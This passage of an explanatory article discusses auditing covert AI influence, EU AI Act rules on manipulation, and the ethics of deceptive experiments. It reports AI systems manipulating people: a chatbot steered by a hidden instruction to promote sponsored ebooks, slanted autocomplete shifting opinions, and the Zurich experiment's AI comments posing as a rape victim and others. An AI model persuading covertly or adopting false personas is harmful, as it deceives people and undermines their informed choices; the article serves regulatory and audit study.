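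The filter significantly changed the models' answers to most of the questions. The average is 86.2% in the abstract but 83.8% in the results section, which matches the figures for the individual models. When the models chose between a good trait and a bad one, they almost always linked the filtered faces with the good trait, so they showed a halo effect much as people do.

These percentages show how often differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. With 462 faces in each set, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations in a model's answers would be enough to reach significance. The models were also small, at 4 to 13 billion parameters, because the researchers were not licensed to send the photographs to commercial services. An evaluator would have to check whether larger and newer models behave differently.

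The study is a good example of a paired audit in which the judge is the system under test. It also suggests a safer way to use AI judges. A model asked how trustworthy a candidate looks may react to the filter more or less strongly than people do. If the evaluator asks a narrower question, such as how far apart the corners of the mouth are, a halo effect is less likely to distort the answer. The evaluator can then measure the effect on trust in an experiment with people.

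If a broad judgement is unavoidable, people should rate a random sample of the same pairs. The evaluator can then correct the judge's result:

corrected shift = judge's average shift over all pairs + average of (people's shift − judge's shift) over the sample

Suppose the judge's ratings of 10,000 pairs show that an app raises trust by 0.30 points. In a sample of 300 pairs, the judge's ratings rise by 0.28 points, but people's ratings rise by only 0.10. The corrected estimate is 0.30 + (0.10 − 0.28), or 0.12 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 pairs that people rated, so having the judge rate 10,000 pairs helps less than it seems to.

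The sample has to include the subtlest changes, because judges that do well on obvious cases can fail on subtle ones. DeepMind's judge did much worse on borderline cues than on clear ones, and GPT-4o missed most of the least visible changes in the SCOOTER tests. DarkBench+ takes a vote among several models, which corrects mistakes that only one of them makes. A vote would not correct a bias that the models share, such as the preference for filtered faces that all seven models showed in the beauty-filter study.

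## What do the law and research ethics require?

The European Union's AI Act prohibits covert influence only when it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so most of the effects measured so far would probably be legal. For example, if an audit showed that a photo app enlarges the smiles of one party's candidates, and an experiment showed that larger smiles raise voters' trust, those findings would not be enough to show that the app breaks the law. Experiments on hidden influence also raise an ethical problem, because researchers usually can't describe the influence to participants in advance and still measure it.

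### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act took effect in February 2025. It applies to companies that supply an AI system and to those that use one. A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published the same month, give examples of what the article covers. According to the Commission's web page *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

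The prohibition applies only if everything in the left-hand column is true. The right-hand column suggests evidence for each part.

| What must be true | Evidence that would help to show it |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Awareness tests, hidden instructions, paired audits |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour | Design documents, or a randomised comparison with and without the technique |
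| The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Questions about what people understood when they decided |
| People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | The choices of a comparison group |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Records of injury, illness or financial loss, or evidence that such harm was foreseeable |

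The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include words flashed during a video, quiet sounds masked by louder ones, and images hidden inside other images. Another example is drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another, which doesn't require a stimulus that people cannot perceive.

A technique can be manipulative even if people know about it, provided they cannot control or resist its effect, so a test showing that people are aware of the technique doesn't rule out manipulation. Manipulation can also be unintentional, since a system can learn it from training data. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information.

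**Distortion.** A hidden instruction to promote certain products, like the one in the ebook experiment, would be good evidence of an aim to distort behaviour. Without such evidence, a regulator can show that the system distorts behaviour or is likely to. The European Commission requires a "substantial impact" but gives no numerical threshold. The ebook chatbot more than doubled the share of people choosing a sponsored book, so its influence would be much harder to dismiss as minor than that of the chatbot that barely shifted attitudes to basic income in eight weeks.

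Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group. This idea comes from consumer law, where it is not a statistical test. Regulators can also consider the effect on particular individuals, for instance when a system tailors its messages. A randomised trial is less helpful in those cases because it measures averages.

**Informed decisions.** In the Commission's view, people make an informed decision only if they know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. An evaluator could ask shoppers, just before they buy, which books the chatbot seems to be promoting and what they know about the alternatives. Shoppers who used an unslanted chatbot should answer the same questions for comparison.

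**Harm** is probably the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the European Commission says the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". If a chatbot persuades a million people to buy a $7.40 book they don't want, they lose $7.4 million between them, but it is hard to argue that any of them suffers significant harm. Small shifts in votes raise the same difficulty. The guidelines mention harm to society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals.

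Consumer law has no such threshold. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a customer's decision. The ebook chatbot seems more likely to break that rule than Article 5.

Anyone affected by a prohibited system can complain to a national regulator, but they are unlikely to do so if they never notice its influence. Regulators can also investigate on their own initiative, and other people or organisations with grounds for suspicion can complain, so outside auditors can help.

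### The 2026 amendments

In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists harmful manipulation as a prohibited practice and still refers readers to the 2025 guidelines.

A separate rule, more relevant to retouching, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read. Its grace period for older systems also ended on December 2. The rule exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the original. A filter that evens out the lighting might be exempt, while one that makes people look ten years younger might not. Even if a filter must mark its output, viewers won't know about the mark unless the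 platform shows it to them.

Visible labels have limits too. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that telling people they are talking to an AI does not stop them becoming attached to it or being harmed by its advice over months or years. He also cites evidence that such labels can increase trust. The Commission accepts that some deceptive techniques may still distort behaviour after disclosure.

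### What does "subliminal" mean in law?

The Act does not define "subliminal". On a narrow reading, a technique is subliminal only if people are unaware of the stimulus itself. Psychologists usually use the word this way, but this reading would make this part of the ban nearly useless, because few AI systems rely on unseen stimuli and such stimuli seem to have little lasting effect.

In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, Grady (2022) concluded that the original proposal rested on unfounded fears and would hold back legitimate uses of AI. Cohen also criticised the concept, but wanted a new legal framework instead.

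In *The AI Act needs a practical definition of ‘subliminal techniques’* (2023), Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues propose a wider definition that also covers visible techniques whose influence people are unlikely to recognise. They argue that this would catch the troubling cases without overburdening companies or regulators. As Franklin and colleagues describe the proposal, an evaluator must check first whether people are unaware of the influence, then whether the technique significantly reduces their capacity to act on their own values, and finally whether it increases the risk of harm.

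Liberties, a civil-liberties group, asked the Commission to include any method that influences people without their awareness. In *Regulating the Unseen*, Denemark counts deepfakes, psychologically targeted messages and bot networks as subliminal methods.

One objection is that people seldom know exactly what influenced them. A shopper may not realise that she chose a wine for its label, and a voter may not realise that he likes a candidate's voice. If all such influence counts as subliminal, the word no longer separates suspicious techniques from ordinary ones, and the conditions about distortion and harm must do so instead.

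The Commission's guidelines come close to the wider reading. They describe subliminal techniques as capable of influencing people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. But most of their examples are of stimuli that people don't consciously perceive, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. The dispute matters less than it did under the original proposal, which covered only "subliminal techniques" in this clause. The final Act also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques.

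#### A beauty filter

Suppose a financial adviser uses a beauty filter on sales calls. On the narrow reading, the filter is not subliminal, because clients can see the adviser's face. On the wider reading, it could be subliminal if clients don't realise that it has made them more trusting. To show a breach, a regulator would still need evidence that the filter substantially impaired clients' decisions and was likely to cause them serious losses. The filter studies described earlier mostly measured first impressions and produced conflicting results on trust.

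The Act exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes, such as filtering a dating photograph, from the duties it places on users. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the filter, or a criminal who uses it for a romance scam.

#### Slanted autocomplete

A writing assistant that favours one side of the death penalty debate is not subliminal on the narrow reading either, because writers can read every suggestion. It fits the wider reading better than the filter does, because most people in the experiments denied that it had influenced them, though their denials are imperfect evidence. If the company slanted the assistant deliberately, a regulator might also call it purposefully manipulative.

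A harmful decision is harder to identify. The experiments measured opinions, and a change of opinion about the death penalty does not in itself harm anyone physically or financially. Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a distorted preference may lead to harmful behaviour much later. The Commission treats interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as relevant, but the Act still requires a decision and a likely harm. An assistant that steered sick people away from effective treatment would be a much clearer case.

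Neither example is likely to be illegal without serious harm, whichever reading the court adopts. But the reading affects whether an evaluator should test people's perception of a stimulus or their recognition of its influence.

### The code of practice for AI developers

Article 5 prohibits particular practices. Developers who follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* should also look for risks in advance. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their obligations under the Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the most advanced models.

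Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that these developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, for each risk, developers must write scenarios of how the harm could happen. They then estimate its likelihood and severity, decide whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, reduce it and assess it again.

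A manipulation scenario might involve a campaign that uses a model to talk to millions of voters. Experiments like Google DeepMind's could show how much such conversations change beliefs, but a developer would also need a trial in ordinary use to estimate how many voters would have these conversations. The code seems better suited than Article 5 to small effects on many people, because ALLAI includes harm to democratic processes among the risks that developers should consider. The code would not cover a simple beauty filter, which doesn't need an advanced general-purpose model.

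### How to test people without telling them everything

The European Commission says scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI, because the AI Act excludes systems built and used solely for research. A separate exclusion for product development does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it to test a covert filter on its customers. Data protection law and the usual ethical standards apply whether or not the Act does.

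Those standards normally require informed consent, which is a problem when a study depends on people not noticing the influence. If an evaluator tells voters that software has enlarged a candidate's smile, they will look for the enlargement, and the experiment will no longer measure how it affects people who don't know about it. Researchers usually deal with this by combining several safeguards.

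- **Consent to incomplete disclosure.** Participants learn what they will do, what the risks are and that the researchers will explain the full purpose only at the end. The missing detail should not be something that would have made them refuse.
- **Low stakes.** The experiment uses invented candidates or small bonuses, as DeepMind did, so that a successful manipulation costs people little.
- **Ethics review.** A committee independent of the researchers decides whether the deception is necessary and the risk acceptable. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, points out that academic reviewers already deal with deception and meaningful consent, while reviews by AI companies and computer-science conferences often lack a substantive focus on influence.
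- **Full debriefing.** After the awareness questions, the researchers explain what they changed and why, and ideally show the original beside the altered version.
- **A right to withdraw data.** Participants can have their answers deleted once they know what the study was really about.

Each safeguard has drawbacks. A consent form that mentions possible editing is more honest than one that says only that some details can't be shared until later, but it may put people on their guard, as the consent form in the eight-week chatbot trial may have. An evaluator could randomly vary the wording to measure how much difference it makes.

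Debriefing may also fail to undo the influence. In the experiment on slanted autocomplete, telling people about the bias right after they wrote did not detectably reduce the shift in their attitudes. Researchers who change people's views on a real policy should therefore do more than disclose the influence. They could give participants the arguments the AI left out, then measure their attitudes again to see whether this worked.

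Withdrawals can bias the results if the people whose views changed most are also the most annoyed, and so the most likely to withdraw. Researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich did not get consent from the people they studied. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that people reviewed the comments before they were posted. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor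 and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Like the Facebook users whose News Feeds changed in 2012, the forum's members did not know they were in an experiment. Yet the researchers told the AI models that the users had "provided informed consent", iAfrica reports. The researchers wrote in a draft of their findings that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, judging by how often users marked their view as changed. They also wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have produced the comments. That is weak evidence that users were unaware, since a reader can suspect a bot without saying so.

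The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject's "high societal importance" made such a study crucial. Their reasoning has some merit, because people who have signed a consent form know they are being studied, and a trial with volunteers can't fully reproduce an argument between strangers online.

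Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the idea that the experiment was low risk. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she calls it one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. The moderators also disputed that it was necessary, pointing out that OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also call the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, though their title makes clear that they don't oppose such experiments in general.

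Ethics review did not prevent this. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), of The Washington Post, that a faculty committee had reviewed the project, which included four studies. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had warned that the Reddit experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding. The university promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

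The eight-week chatbot trial seems to weaken the argument from necessity, because its participants had agreed to join a study without knowing about the hidden instruction. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators for permission and recruited members willing to receive some undisclosed AI replies over several months. The team would have had to post those replies on a private copy of the forum, because anyone could read them on the public one, including people the researchers could never identify or debrief.
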